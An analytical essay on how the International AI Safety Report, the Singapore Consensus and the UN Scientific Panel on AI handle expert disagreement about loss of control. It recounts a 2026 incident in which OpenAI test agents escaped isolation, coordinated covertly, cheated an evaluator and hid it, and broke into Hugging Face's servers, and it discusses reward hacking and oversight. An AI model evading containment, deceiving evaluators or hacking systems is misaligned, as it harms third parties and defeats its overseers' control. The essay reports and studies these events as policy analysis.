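The rest of the 2026 edition gives little reason to read this as a sign that the experts had moved closer together. The edition reported wide disagreement about loss of control, the future of work, and whether automated research would greatly speed up AI development. It also covered a narrower range of subjects, which it described as those where "scientific understanding is thinnest", and this should leave the contributors with more to disagree about. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about the danger of catastrophe, were both still advisers.

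The wording most likely became milder because new writers rephrased a familiar disclaimer. Contributors' views may have converged somewhat, but this is hard to check because no edition counts how many contributors hold each view. The milder wording is poor evidence of convergence, and governments should not read it as a finding.

### The narrowing to "emerging risks"

The change in scope is the best documented of the three reasons, because the writers announced it. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, each of which had its own section in 2025, to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. Bengio wrote that the team did this after "extensive consultation", because uncertainty about frontier risks is high and rigorous analysis of them is therefore especially valuable. The UN Panel, which was supposed to cover some of the broader concerns, had not yet published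 anything when the 2026 edition came out. Its preliminary report followed almost five months later.

The reasons for narrowing the scope are sensible, but the resulting boundary is unclear. The global divide in AI research and the concentration of the AI market also lost the sections they had in 2025, and the footnote explaining the narrower scope does not name them. The 2026 edition added a section on human autonomy, which covers people who rely too heavily on AI advice or become attached to "companion" apps. These apps have tens of millions of users and may well deserve a section, but it is not obvious why their effects are considered to arise at the frontier and biased decisions are not.

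The narrowing also affects comparisons of how contested the editions are. A larger share of the 2026 text concerns disputed questions, partly because the team sought out uncertain subjects. A government therefore cannot use that larger share to judge whether AI scientists disagree more than they did a year earlier.

About a week after the 2025 edition came out, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology released a policy brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025). He objected that the team had listed risks without explaining how it chose them or discussing whether the list was complete.

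His complaint is part of a broader argument from system safety, an engineering discipline that manages hazards across a whole system, including its machinery, operators, managers and rules. Dobbe relies on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, who warns against confusing safety with reliability. A facial recognition program may work perfectly and still do grave harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. An unreliable weather model may be safe enough for aviation, because pilots update its forecasts with live measurements and train for sudden changes. On this view, studying an AI model alone cannot establish that it is safe. Dobbe pointed out that the 2025 glossary defined a "system" as models plus components such as interfaces and filters, and left out the people who use them. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

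The two complaints are connected, because a team that thinks of safety as a property of models will tend to list harms from bad outputs and techniques to prevent them. It may overlook harms that occur when a model does what its owner wants, or when a hospital gives staff no time to check the model's advice. Dobbe acknowledged that the 2025 edition had a wide scope and mentioned system safety in its chapter on managing risks, but he regretted that the idea did not appear in the executive summary.

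Part of the process was already on record in the interim edition, where Bengio thanked the Expert Advisory Panel for "initially shaping the report's scope". This shows who had influence, but not what they argued about or rejected. The 2026 edition goes further by stating a principle of selection, but the phrase "extensive consultation" leaves Dobbe's question about process largely unanswered. The writers also partly addressed his substantive criticisms. In the loss-of-control section they considered what access and permissions people give an AI system and how critical its surroundings are, and they added a section on how society can absorb failures. They listed Dobbe among the edition's informal reviewers, but that does not show he was satisfied, particularly as the same edition dropped the environmental impact of AI, one of his main concerns.

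### The February sentence and the summer of 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities" for loss of control. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's servers, so at first sight the assessment seems badly wrong.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, reported that the OpenAI agents had communicated and collaborated before the attack, and that Anthropic agents had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies. In August 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation of the OpenAI case. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the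 attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The incident does not count as a loss of control under the report's definition. The first half of the definition, that systems operate outside anyone's control, fits at least the three days of the attack, when nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents or knew what they were doing. But the report's chapter on loss of control also requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them.

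However, the February sentence is about capabilities, and a system can have a capability without producing the worst outcome. The February assessment listed seven relevant abilities: acting autonomously, deceiving people, inferring what others believe, recognizing tests, evading oversight, persuading people, and copying itself to new machines. The agents in July clearly acted autonomously and evaded oversight, and their covert cooperation suggests some capacity for concealment. None of these accounts shows them copying themselves to outside machines to survive a shutdown, or defeating attempts to stop them. The assessment had said that a loss of control would require several of the abilities together, over long periods and in real-world conditions, whereas the July agents showed part of that combination for a few days.

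The quality of the defences also matters, because an agent that escapes from a badly secured environment has shown less ability than one that escapes from a well-secured environment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which uses a looser definition, said its default interpretation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

The claim is also limited to "current" systems. The 2026 edition is based on evidence published before December 2025, and its claim can be true of the systems of that time even if later systems are different. The same sentence includes a warning that AI was improving in the relevant areas.

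The events of the summer undermine the reasons Bengio and colleagues gave for the February sentence, though they do not contradict the sentence itself. Bengio and colleagues had written that researchers saw these abilities in rudimentary form in specific laboratory settings, and that models that displayed them typically failed in basic ways or were detected. In July the agents began in a test environment but broke into a real company's servers, and OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to them.

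The case also exposes a weakness in the definition of loss of control, which covers only escapes that people cannot reverse, or can reverse only at extreme cost. Incidents that end in time therefore do not count. The clearest disproof of the February sentence would be a catastrophe, and correcting the report after that would be of little use. The next edition could avoid this problem by stating which of the seven abilities AI systems have already shown outside the laboratory, and against what defences.

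## Agreement on research priorities in the Singapore Consensus

The Safety Report had to address how likely a loss of control is, and could report only that experts disagree. The Singapore Consensus covers which research on AI safety should come first, and people can often agree on that while disagreeing about the size of the danger. For example, they may want detailed logs of what AI agents do for different reasons. A researcher who fears that agents will escape human control wants the logs as an early warning. A bank wants them to find out which agent paid the wrong account, even if it thinks the fear of escape is nonsense.

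### Sunstein's idea

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of agreement in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People reach one when they accept a particular result without agreeing on the theory that would justify it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they believe we have duties to nature itself, because they want to keep ecosystems stable, or because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein was mainly interested in judges, who must decide cases alongside colleagues with different philosophies and have little time to argue about them. He thought that judges who kept quiet about deep theory could settle cases and still respect one another. He also accepted that people can agree in this way on a bad result.

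Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in 2021. They argued that researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers could work together on policy without first settling which matters more.

The Singapore Consensus is a consensus only in the loose sense that everyone can accept the text for their own reasons. That may still be what research funders need, because they can choose good projects without knowing the probability of human extinction.

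### How the 2025 edition came about

The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by a planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT. The committee drew on the Safety Report and about a dozen other sources, including research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. It sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it on 26 April 2025. Participants commented over several rounds, in writing and in person. The Singapore AI Safety Institute announced the result on 8 May in a short notice with the same title (2025).

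In the Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues wanted to record "points of broad consensus". They mention no vote and no rule for handling objections, so they presumably reworded or dropped whatever drew serious complaint. They also made agreement easier by leaving out research on AI policy, so nobody had to say whether governments should slow AI down or restrict open models. Because researchers define terms such as "alignment" in incompatible ways, they stated how they would use each term without claiming that their definitions were better than others.

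The Singapore Consensus sorts research into three areas. The first, risk assessment, includes the problem of letting outsiders test a company's model. Ideally the testers would have no direct access to the model's parameters, so they could not copy the model, and the company would not know which tests they ran, so it could not prepare the model for them. Song and colleagues think this is technically possible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires.

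The second area is development, which covers how companies design and train a system and check that it behaves as intended. One problem is making open-weight models resist tampering, since a few dozen steps of retraining on harmful material can often undo the best protections.

The third area, control, concerns systems already in use. Song and colleagues want researchers to build shared systems for logging serious incidents, and note that Boeing and Airbus share safety information even though they compete for customers. They call this an "area of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals can share because it gives neither of them much advantage. This is again the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, since the companies or countries involved all want to avoid accidents but may agree on little else.

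The first area includes loss of control. Song and colleagues quote the Safety Report on how widely experts differ about this risk, and they treat the disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk, which a sceptic could accept. But their only example of expert opinion is the 2023 statement in which AI executives and researchers called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, which represents only one end of the range.

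### What changed in 2026

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. The revised text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), followed in July. Its main change was to make societal resilience a fourth research area. The 2025 version covered the subject in a single paragraph at the end of the chapter on control. The contributors gave it its own chapter because incidents of misuse and malfunction had multiplied, which they took as a sign that prevention alone was not enough. The new chapter covers ways to patch vulnerable software faster, report incidents and identify AI agents online. It also includes work on monitoring how AI spreads and who uses it, which moved from the chapter on control.

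Open-weight models are a large part of the case for resilience, because their safeguards are still easy to remove. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as post-training methods did. But researchers do not yet know which capabilities such filtering works for, so it makes sense to prepare in case prevention fails.

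The 2026 edition also expresses more doubt about some research done in the name of safety. In 2025 the main worry about scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems help people supervise stronger ones, was that it might not work on systems far more capable than humans. The new edition adds that it could make matters worse if companies use it to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. The contributors warn against "safetywashing", or justifying work as safety research when it brings no net gain in safety. They also say it is unclear how much practical value there is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model represents ideas internally. The chapter on control no longer includes a paragraph on corrigibility, the problem of building powerful systems that let people correct them or shut them down.

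A companion report on AI agents compares what developers do with what authorities in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU recommend or require, and looks for principles that several of them have adopted independently. Independent adoption is arguably better evidence of agreement than approval of a text at a conference, because a company that restricts its own agents gives something up. However, the report warns that there is less convergence on agents than in more established areas of AI risk, and it calls its findings exploratory.

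The conclusion of the main report lists several limitations. The contributors wrote in English and came from only some parts of the world, while an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. They report a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities", but a few lines later say that not all contributors agree on "how to best prioritize" the research. This probably means that they agree about what belongs on the list but disagree about the order. They also mention discussing "some points of disagreement" but do not say there what the points were, which would matter to a government that can fund only a few projects.

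The new edition also makes more claims about danger. It warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years", and describes credible fears that some AI systems will soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". It repeats that current systems cannot bring about a loss of control, but its section on assessing that risk omits the 2025 passage on how widely expert opinion varies. New incidents may well justify stronger warnings, but not the removal of that passage, because the Safety Report had recorded only five months earlier that experts still disagreed.

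### Statements that people sign

The closing statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, can be blunter because participants who disagree need not sign them. Bengio, Russell and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

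The 2026 Singapore text treats the definition of clear red lines for loss of control as a topic for research. The same four convenors sit on its steering committee, so the difference probably has little to do with the leaders' beliefs. The procedure is a better explanation, because a text that more than 100 people from companies, governments and universities are supposed to accept cannot go much further than the most reluctant of them will allow.

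A signature on a Dialogues statement shows that the signer endorses a specific claim about danger. It gives no information about people who declined to sign or were not invited. The Singapore texts list more people, but a listing shows only that the person took part and contributed. A government would learn more from either series if the organisers published how many participants rejected each point and why.

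### From "worth studying" to "a serious risk"

A report that more than 100 experts from 13 countries made loss of control a research priority shows that experts agree it is a serious risk only if one accepts several premises, most of them weak. A minister who heard the report could easily draw that conclusion, although The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* did not do so in its coverage of the 2025 text.

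A reader who takes the Singapore Consensus as evidence of agreement on a single research topic has to assume that every listed contributor endorsed that topic. But the contributors acknowledge that they differ over priorities, and a participant with doubts about one topic had little reason to delay a document that covers dozens.

People may also want research on a danger they think is unlikely. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% expects the programme to save $200 billion (20% × one tenth × $10 trillion). An expert who puts it at 0.1% expects the programme to save $1 billion, which is ten times its cost. Both should support the programme even though their estimates differ by a factor of 200, and so should anyone who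 puts the chance above 0.01%. So even if all 100 contributors do endorse the research, the minister can conclude only that none of them thinks the risk is negligible.

Even that may be too much, because much of the research has other uses. The bank that wants logs of what its agents do would want them even if there were no chance of losing control. And people who are more afraid of AI don't always support more of the research. Someone who thinks the danger is extreme might oppose work on scalable oversight because, as the 2026 contributors say, it could help companies build systems nobody can monitor.

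The minister would learn more from a ranking of research priorities. If the same $100 million could go either to research on loss of control or to research on fraud by AI agents, the expert who puts the danger at 20% and the expert who puts it at 0.1% might well choose differently. Their choices would reveal what they believe about the danger, but the Singapore contributors did not settle which research should come first.

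Direct evidence lets us safely conclude that some risks on the list are serious. The 2026 edition cites a Unicef finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said their images had been turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. This is clearly a serious harm, whether or not there is a consensus on research priorities. The minister would rely on the list only where direct evidence is thin, and in those cases the list gives very little support for concluding that a risk is serious.

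### Who was in the room

The minister's last assumption, that the contributors speak for AI experts in general, is doubtful. The organisers chose whom to invite, and people who think AI safety research is a distraction have little reason to attend a conference on its priorities. Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, three of the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe, appear in neither list of contributors. Seven contributors to the 2026 edition are from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The purpose of the exercise may also have discouraged dissent. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus", and organisers with that aim are less likely to seek out people who disagree.

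The organisers reply, in effect, that they took suggestions from universities, companies and civil society, and they call the Singapore Consensus a living document on which any researcher may comment. The 2026 list includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as officials from several governments. Many of these people work for competing companies, and some of their employers could lose money if governments took AI risks more seriously. Their agreement is evidence that competitors consider some safety research worth sharing.

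People can differ in nationality and employer and still hold similar views about catastrophe. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges limitations concerning language, geography and people who do not use AI, but none concerning experts who think the danger is exaggerated. Inviting comments does little to bring in their views, since a researcher who rejects the whole project is unlikely to suggest edits.

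The 2025 and 2026 lists of participants allow a rough check of whether the agreement depends on who took part. Only about a fifth of the ordinary contributors in 2026 had also been on the 2025 list, so the agreement held among largely new contributors. But all eight members of the original planning committee returned, and two of the three lead writers had helped coordinate the writing in 2025, so the lists don't show whether the agreement would hold with different drafters.

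The selection of participants therefore probably explains why everyone at these meetings thought safety research was important. It explains less about which projects they favoured, because researchers who are equally worried about AI still disagree about whether interpretability or scalable oversight is worth funding. Governments should use the Singapore texts to learn which projects researchers favour, since the texts are a better guide to that than to how important researchers think safety research is.

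### Effects on research plans

The contributors hope to influence research funding, but so far the clearest result of the 2025 edition is that a second edition followed in 2026. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which helped to run the process, calls the 2025 edition a "globally aligned research roadmap" and a common language for international cooperation. The officials name no funder, institute or laboratory that changed its plans because of it. The chapters of the 2026 edition open with updates on new findings and incidents, and none of these updates describes a laboratory or funder following the 2025 list. The contributors write that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety work.

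Any influence of the Singapore Consensus on the work of funders and laboratories would be hard to detect. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and two other organisations announced an effort to expand safety research on systems of many interacting agents. The Singapore Consensus had listed failures of such systems as a research problem a year earlier, but it may have been describing what these organisations already meant to do. People from all three of the named organisations contributed to it, and the planning committee built its draft partly from Google DeepMind's own research agenda. Evidence of an effect would be a funder citing the text in a call for proposals, or a laboratory moving staff to a topic it had previously neglected. Employees who contribute do so in a personal capacity, so they cannot commit their company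 to anything.

Even if the listed research were well funded, it might not prevent many accidents. The 2026 contributors write that companies could have avoided many recent incidents with existing methods, and they doubt that scientific progress is the main bottleneck. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits this account. The 2025 list included containing risky systems, OpenAI staff contributed to both editions, and the UN Panel's default explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Stronger incentives to apply known methods might have helped more than further research, but the Singapore process excludes policy research, so it doesn't cover how governments should provide them.

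## The UN Panel and its threshold for including a finding

The Singapore Consensus could leave the size of the danger open because it only had to list research, but the UN Panel has to assess the risks. Its 40 members include computer scientists, physicists, doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist. They took up their posts in February 2026 and wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks, so they had to decide quickly which claims about AI such a mixed group could endorse.

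### What the resolution asks for

The UN General Assembly adopted the Panel's four-page founding text, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote. The text calls for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research on non-military AI. The Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They may also form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

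The resolution contains no rule for what the members should do when they disagree, and the words "consensus" and "disagreement" do not appear in it. The only agreement it calls for is among governments, which are to look for "common understandings" on AI governance in talks led by the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue. Yet near the start of its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as being to "document international scientific consensus and disagreements". That is a sensible reading of a request for scientific assessments, but it is the Panel's own. The members were free to pick any decision rule, and they chose to promise governments an account of disagreement.

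The resolution is more detailed about who may serve. The Secretary-General ran an open call and recommended 40 people, whom the Assembly then appointed for three years. He had to weigh expertise in AI and related fields against regional and gender balance, and to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest.

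Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. The 40 people appointed come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The Inquirer reports that the Trump administration complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the Panel.

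None of these criteria concerns a candidate's views on the dangers of AI, so a panel can be balanced by continent even if most of its members share the same view on loss of control.

### A floor or a majority

Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, explained the threshold at the launch on 1 July 2026. She said that forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The National paraphrased this as the Panel requiring broad scientific consensus before including a finding.

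The disclaimer in the report is looser. The members affirm a "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They describe their agreement as broad but "not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous. The disclaimer does not state whether any member actually rejects a point.

These two rules differ in whether one member can keep a sentence out of the report. A single objection is enough if all 40 members must agree, but if broad consensus is sufficient, the others can overrule the objector, and the report does not record the objection. The Panel has given no figure for how broad the consensus had to be. The disclaimer is probably the better guide, because the members put it in writing and Ressa was summarising for reporters.

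Under either rule, a government has trouble interpreting the absence of a finding. Suppose two panels of 40 experts consider the same three sentences, and each panel publishes only the sentences that at least 32 of its members accept.

| Proposed sentence | Members of the first panel who accept it | Members of the second panel who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| No known method guarantees that an AI agent will follow instructions. | 39 | 36 |
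| The chance of a severe loss of control by 2050 is at least 10%. | 25 | 2 |
| The chance of a severe loss of control by 2050 is below 1%. | 5 | 31 |

Both panels publish only the first sentence, even though most members of the first panel are very worried and the second panel is one vote short of telling governments that the risk is tiny. A government could not tell from the report which panel it had commissioned.

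Ressa's image of a floor fits the first panel, where the threshold removed an alarming claim. In the second panel, it removed a reassuring claim, so the published text makes the members look more worried than they are. A high threshold excludes views at both ends of the range of opinion. Readers can't tell whether the remaining text understates or overstates the danger, because that depends on what the members think, which the text doesn't show.

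The rule is also hard to reconcile with the evidence dilemma that the Panel itself presents to governments. Claims about systems that do not exist yet are among the most contested, and firm evidence for them arrives last. If contested findings need the most evidence, the Panel will include these claims last, so its threshold comes close to waiting until the evidence is firm.

There is still a good case for a high threshold. Ressa said that the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". A text that Russian, Chinese, American, Iranian and Israeli experts all contributed to is hard to dismiss as the opinion of one camp, and a lower threshold would have let in guesses that a hostile government could use to discredit the rest. But the Panel's 40 members could have kept the high threshold for findings and also reported the spread of their views on questions where no finding met it.

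### Where the preliminary report names a disagreement

The members do this most fully for economics. They write that forecasts of AI's effect on the economy "span an order of magnitude". In cautious estimates, AI adds less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In intermediate ones, it raises gross domestic product by 5% to 7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. Including that scenario makes the range much wider than an order of magnitude.

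In a footnote, the members use a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters to explain why experts differ. Respondents who assumed the same rate of AI progress still gave very different answers, and the members conclude that "the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances". Bengio told reporters nearly the opposite at the launch, saying that economists typically reach different conclusions because "they have a different mental picture of where AI will go". He may have been thinking of other economists, but the difference affects how governments can find out who has the better forecast. They should watch the next models if Bengio is right, but will learn more by studying how firms and workers adapt if the footnote is right.

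The second named disagreement is about elections. In a box on deepfakes, the members describe a presidential election that Romania's constitutional court annulled after claims of digital interference. Test accounts had reportedly seen one candidate's content several times more often than a rival's, but the platform disputed this. The members write that some experts associate such cases with AI-enabled interference, while others "contest that characterization". Fifteen pages earlier, they mention "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes" without qualification, so someone who read only that chapter would think the matter was settled.

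On jobs, the members draw a finding from conflicting results. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, whereas Danish data show effects near zero. The members call this evidence that the same technology produces different outcomes under different institutions. It may be, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, and the members give no Danish figure for that group, so the two results may not conflict. Near the end of the report they are more careful, and say that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects.

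The Panel's members name no disagreement about loss of control, the subject that divides experts most. They write that as systems gain agency, the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly", and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage it. Five months earlier, the Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, had told governments that expert opinion on this risk varies greatly. The Panel's members knew that report, since they cite it as a source for the evidence dilemma. The chapters do not mention human extinction, which some experts consider plausible.

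The threshold may explain the wording. A sceptic can accept that the risk grows as agents gain more freedom to act, because the sentence does not specify whether it grows from one in a million to two in a million or from 5% to 20%. Forty people can agree on the direction of a risk even if they could not agree on its size, but governments need to know the size to decide how much to spend on the problem.

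The members also list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on productivity, its environmental footprint and the danger that private groups will use it to make biological weapons. These areas are only examples, and loss of control is not among them. The list is useful, but it records gaps in the evidence, where nobody knows the answer, rather than disagreements, where people think they know and contradict one another.

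The members applied the threshold unevenly, as the report's treatment of the pace of progress shows. At the launch, Bengio said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, while others think there is a good chance that the exponential trend will continue. He said there was no evidence for a plateau, but allowed that companies might "hit a wall" the next month. He also said that the report "really hammers" this uncertainty. Yet under the heading of possible trajectories, the report gives only one sequence, from early agents, through networks of agents and robots, to self-improving systems and "exponential acceleration of the technology". A shortage of energy and good data hampers steady progress in this sequence, but the report includes no trajectory that ends in a plateau.

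This sequence seems unlikely to be the minimum on which 40 experts agree. More likely, a few specialists drafted the chapter and the other members had little time to challenge it. The same may be true of the claim that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. Ressa called this the strongest directional claim in the report. It is a judgement about policy, although the panel says it does not prescribe policy.

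### The charge of smoothing

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, accused the Panel of presenting "a smoothed broad consensus". All five work at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so they are not objecting to the idea of having one. They argue that 40 experts from many disciplines and regions will inevitably disagree, and that the value of an independent panel lies in showing governments where its members disagree.

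They overstate the case in two small ways. They treat documenting disagreement as part of the Panel's mandate, but the General Assembly never mentioned it. They also quote the disclaimer as saying that no member endorses every point, when it only allows members to disagree. Neither error weakens the argument much, because the Panel set itself the same standard and did not meet it on loss of control. The criticism is weaker for economics, where the members reported the range of forecasts and partly explained it.

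Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk but covers everyday harms thinly. This complaint is less convincing, because the members give far more pages to deepfakes, children, neglected languages, mental health and the gap between rich and poor countries than to losing control of AI. But it is fair to ask how the members ranked their topics, since the report doesn't explain this.

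Three of their five proposals concern how the Panel reaches its conclusions (the other two deal with funding and conflicts of interest). They want the Panel to publish a method that states how it weighs evidence, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions. They also want summaries of meetings, records of deliberation and replies to outside comments. Where there is no consensus, they want the Panel to set out the competing views and the basis for each, in calibrated language that shows how strong the evidence is. The preliminary report has no scale for expressing this. The Panel's members rely on "may" and "could", which cover everything from a remote possibility to a near certainty.

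Under the third proposal, an entry on loss of control would begin with what nearly everyone accepts, such as the absence of any guarantee that agents follow instructions. It would then give the case for expecting a severe loss of control, the case for thinking that ordinary engineering will prevent one, and the Panel's confidence in the evidence for each. Tucker and colleagues do not ask the Panel to report how many members hold each view, but without that count, a view held by two members would look as weighty as one held by 25.

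Publishing the deliberations is riskier. Some members live under governments with strong views about AI, and they may speak less freely if officials at home can read what they said. An anonymous count of positions would give governments most of the benefit with much less risk to the members.

The co-chairs had partly answered this criticism before anyone made it. Ressa said at the launch that the report was a baseline, not the last word, and the members promised to update it as the evidence changed. Bengio defended the Panel's silence on policy by arguing that "the truth gets distorted" when facts and preferences mix, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. That is a sound reason to keep governments out of the drafting, but it has little bearing on disagreement among the scientists, which is itself a fact. Lack of time is a better excuse for the uneven text and missing procedures,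 but it doesn't really excuse the silence on loss of control, since one sentence from the Safety Report would have been enough.

### The brief on the OpenAI agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to loss of control in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a human directing the individual steps. According to its web page, the brief draws on disclosures by the two companies, METR's independent investigation, and wider research.

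The brief separates what the incident showed from what might follow from it. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes some of the passages on what the incident showed. Several layers of safeguards failed at once, including network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and response. The agents pursued a goal "that developers had not assigned", which was to cheat on the test and conceal the evidence.

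The members then draw conclusions from this about more capable systems. An ordinary AI system's wrong answers usually come from misunderstanding or missing knowledge, so making it more competent tends to help. If a system is misaligned, meaning that its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, more competence makes things worse because the system gets better at pursuing that goal. It may also get better at finding loopholes and hiding what it does. By this argument, the fact that OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped these agents is weak evidence that people could stop stronger ones.

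What the incident shows depends largely on whether the agents had a goal of their own. The brief discusses reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the reward itself. OpenAI was testing the agents, and one could say that they pursued what the test rewarded and found an outrageous way to get it. The incident is consistent with two views. A sceptic would conclude that developers need better tests and stronger containment. Someone more worried would reply that every system learns from imperfect rewards, so a better test only changes which loophole the next agent finds.

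The press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), contains both readings of the incident. The default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The other, which the release calls "more insidious and grave", is that agents can pick up aims of their own from the way developers now train them, and can break safety rules on purpose. The release also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". This does not follow from the default interpretation, because if OpenAI neglected basic precautions, the incident is little evidence of how well those precautions work. The claim depends on the second reading and on an expectation that future agents will understand safeguards and plan around them.

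In his summary, Bengio said that loss of control needs a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had been present together in a real system. This account also accommodates both camps, since a security engineer can work on the environment while a safety researcher works on the goal.

The press release and the web page both attribute the findings to the Panel as a whole. Neither mentions a member who disagreed or shows how the members divided between the two readings. Differences of emphasis became public that month, when Panel member Joelle Barral warned against investing in fear. A government choosing between enforcing stricter security and changing how companies train agents would want to know whether most of the Panel favours one explanation.

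The members gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, which avoided the most divisive question. They also made no recommendations, and instead reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. The brief is more informative than the July report because readers can at least see where the evidence stops and the extrapolation begins. It also suits the threshold, because nearly any expert can accept that the same mechanisms "could" lead to worse outcomes in stronger systems, even one who thinks this very unlikely. The Panel issued the brief as an advance unedited version and says it will post later versions alongside the earlier ones. It could therefore still add how many members find the graver reading persuasive, and readers would see the change.

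## False balance and false consensus on extinction risk

The UN Panel did not show governments how its members were divided on loss of control. Writers can mislead governments about a disputed danger by presenting two positions as equally supported when they are not (false balance), or by presenting a claim as agreed when a substantial share of qualified experts dispute it (false consensus).

Whether an assessment has made either error depends partly on facts outside its text. It shows false balance only if one position has more support than the other, in the evidence or among experts, and false consensus only if enough qualified experts disagree. A critic who doesn't know how evidence or expert opinion is distributed cannot know whether either accusation is fair, however one-sided or evasive the text may seem.

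### The climate precedent

The classic study of false balance, *Balance as Bias* (2004) by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In a random sample of 636 articles, about 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations could explain it. Another 35% presented both sides but stressed the human contribution. By 2001 the IPCC had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Reporters who followed the professional norm of quoting both sides had therefore misinformed their readers about the science.

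The Boykoffs could show this because they could compare the newspapers with the IPCC's review of the evidence. That evidence included a temperature record and a well-understood physical mechanism, and it favoured one side. A critic of the Safety Report has no comparable standard for extinction risk. Nobody has observed an AI system of the kind that might cause extinction, and the Safety Report is itself supposed to be the standard account of the science.

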